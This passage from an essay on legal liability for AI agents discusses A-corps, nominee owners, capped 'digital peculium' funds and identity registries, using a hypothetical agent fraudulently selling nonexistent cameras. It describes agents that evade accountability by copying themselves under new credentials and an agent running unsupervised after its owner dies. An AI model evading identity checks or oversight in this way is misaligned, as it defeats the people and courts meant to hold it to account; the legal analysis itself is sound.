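In version B, the stranger could pay Dana to register an A-corp. He would supply $1,000, choose the AI manager and tell it what to sell. The registry would correctly list Dana as the owner, and every sale would carry a valid certificate. But the certificate shows only that an AI had permission to act for the company, not which human was instructing it.

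Dana might take less risk as the owner of an A-corp than as a nominee director, because a director has to supervise the company, while an A-corp's owner can let an AI run it. Dana's liability would normally be limited to the $1,000, which came from the stranger. But a court could ignore that limit because the company was hiding a fraud, and could then hold Dana liable as the owner it could find.

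Arbel and colleagues say that owners could be responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Legislators could turn this into a duty of supervision like a nominee director's. They would also need to require disclosure of anyone who controls the A-corp or takes its profits. In the United States, many states don't make companies disclose their owners, and the federal reporting rules currently exempt companies formed in the country.

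A genuine owner could cause problems too. According to another footnote, an owner who dislikes what the AI is doing with the money might take it all out as dividends and close the company. If she did this just before the camera's buyer complained, the buyer would be suing a company with no money. Courts can reverse some payments that people make to avoid their creditors, but that would take another lawsuit over $4,000.

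### The digital peculium

A simpler proposal is to require each agent to have funds set aside to compensate anyone it harms. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law can give an AI some of a person's responsibilities without deciding whether it is conscious. It compares agents to ships. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, the victim can sue the ship itself, and a court can have it seized and sold.

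When an agent has a known owner, these proposals borrow an idea from Roman slavery. A Roman slave owner could let an enslaved person manage a fund, called a *peculium*, and do business with it on the owner's behalf. If the business went wrong, the owner was liable only for the value of the fund plus any benefit that had already passed to the owner. The modern version, a "digital peculium", would be an insurance policy or money that a third party holds to cover claims, in something like an escrow account.

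Suppose the marketplace requires Dana's agent to have a $1,000 fund, and the buyer pays $4,000 for the nonexistent camera. If liability is capped at the fund's value, how much the buyer can recover depends on where the payment went.

| What happened to the money | Each buyer recovers | Each buyer still loses |
|---|---|---|
| The $4,000 went into the fund and is still there | $4,000 | $0 |
| Someone withdrew the $4,000 and left the original $1,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
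| Someone did the same after selling four cameras | $250 | $3,750 |
| Someone withdrew the $4,000, but insurance covers claims up to $5,000 | $4,000 | $0 |

In version A, the cap could leave the buyer worse off than existing law does. An American court would probably make Dana refund the full $4,000, while a capped fund might pay only $1,000. The Roman rule about benefits would cover the difference if the payment had reached Dana's own account, but not if her agent had spent it on something useless.

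Version B is worse. The stranger puts up $1,000, takes $4,000 and makes $3,000 even after losing the whole fund. If his agent sells 25 nonexistent cameras in an afternoon, he takes $100,000 while still putting up only $1,000. Insurance would protect the buyers only if the policy paid out for deliberate fraud, which insurers usually try to exclude.

The fund would work better as a deposit than as a cap, with the humans liable for the rest. The marketplace could also stop an agent's undelivered sales from exceeding the amount in its fund. That limit would have blocked the camera listing automatically, whether the agent had made a mistake or the stranger was committing fraud. But an honest seller would have to tie up $4,000 to sell one real camera at that price.

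A deposit would be most useful to the buyer in version C, where a thief controls the agent. The buyer could collect $1,000 without proving who posted the listing. Unless she had insurance, Dana would lose her deposit through no fault of her own.

### Agents that come back under another name

An agent that has lost its fund can start again by copying itself and getting new credentials. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which people set up to continue a business after abandoning the old company and its debts. Starting again is harder for a person, because faces and relatives are hard to change.

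They suggest two ways to make this harder. One treats each agent as an individual with a permanent identity. A registrar would check the operator's documents and biometrics, might take a deposit, and could cancel the registration if the agent misbehaved. The other relies on relationships, so no agent could trade unless someone had agreed to monitor it, and its supervisors could face milder penalties when it caused harm. The second approach would suit a lender like Dana quite well because it would give her a role with duties.

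Both approaches would rely on the companies that supply AI models to refuse to run any agent without valid credentials. Every company would have to take part, because an operator refused by one could turn to another. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, used several providers. Someone running a freely downloadable model at home could still avoid the check.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose a more technical check, a system that fingerprints the agent's model and behaviour so that a website can detect if someone swaps in a different model. It also gives the agent a cryptographic identity and a time-limited permission from a human, with collateral committed in advance. This could catch an agent that returned with another agent's credentials, but it wouldn't reveal that the human who signed the permission was a front.

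### The case for holding only humans liable

Many legal scholars think these proposals should not replace human liability. The American law professor Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, considers the "key question for law" to be how to divide rights and duties among human beings when AI causes injuries. In a 2024 article, *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Balkin propose holding the people and organisations that use AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care, so that they cannot escape liability because the software did not intend harm.

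The Walmart comparison also has a weakness that supports their view. An employee has his own savings and freedom to lose, so punishing him adds something to punishing Walmart. If Dana paid for her agent's fund, taking $1,000 from the agent is the same as taking it from her, and she decides whether to replace it. The agent has something separate to lose only if it keeps its own earnings and the owner can't easily take them out.

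Making the agent liable could also shield the people behind it. The scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning algorithms from running businesses because he expects criminals to be their main users. Leibo and colleagues recognise that owners may already try to avoid liability by saying they didn't control or foresee what their agents did, while keeping the profits. California has barred defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. A law that made the agent itself a defendant could bring back a form of that excuse, since the owner could tell the victim to sue the agent.

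Arbel and colleagues want agents' liability to add to their owners' liability, and they urge courts to be aggressive about holding humans responsible. But they also support limited liability, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. Those aims conflict whenever the harm exceeds the fund. It would be safer to start with full liability for anyone who lends an identity for money, and to offer a cap only to owners who can show they supervised the agent and gave it enough money for the risks it took.

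Holding only humans liable doesn't work when there is no human left. Leibo and colleagues describe an agent that earns enough to pay for its own server and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue, but the account used to pay for the server still exists. A court could seize that account to both compensate the victim and stop the agent. If legislators let victims bring a claim against the account itself, as they can against a ship, the court might not need to treat the agent as a person.
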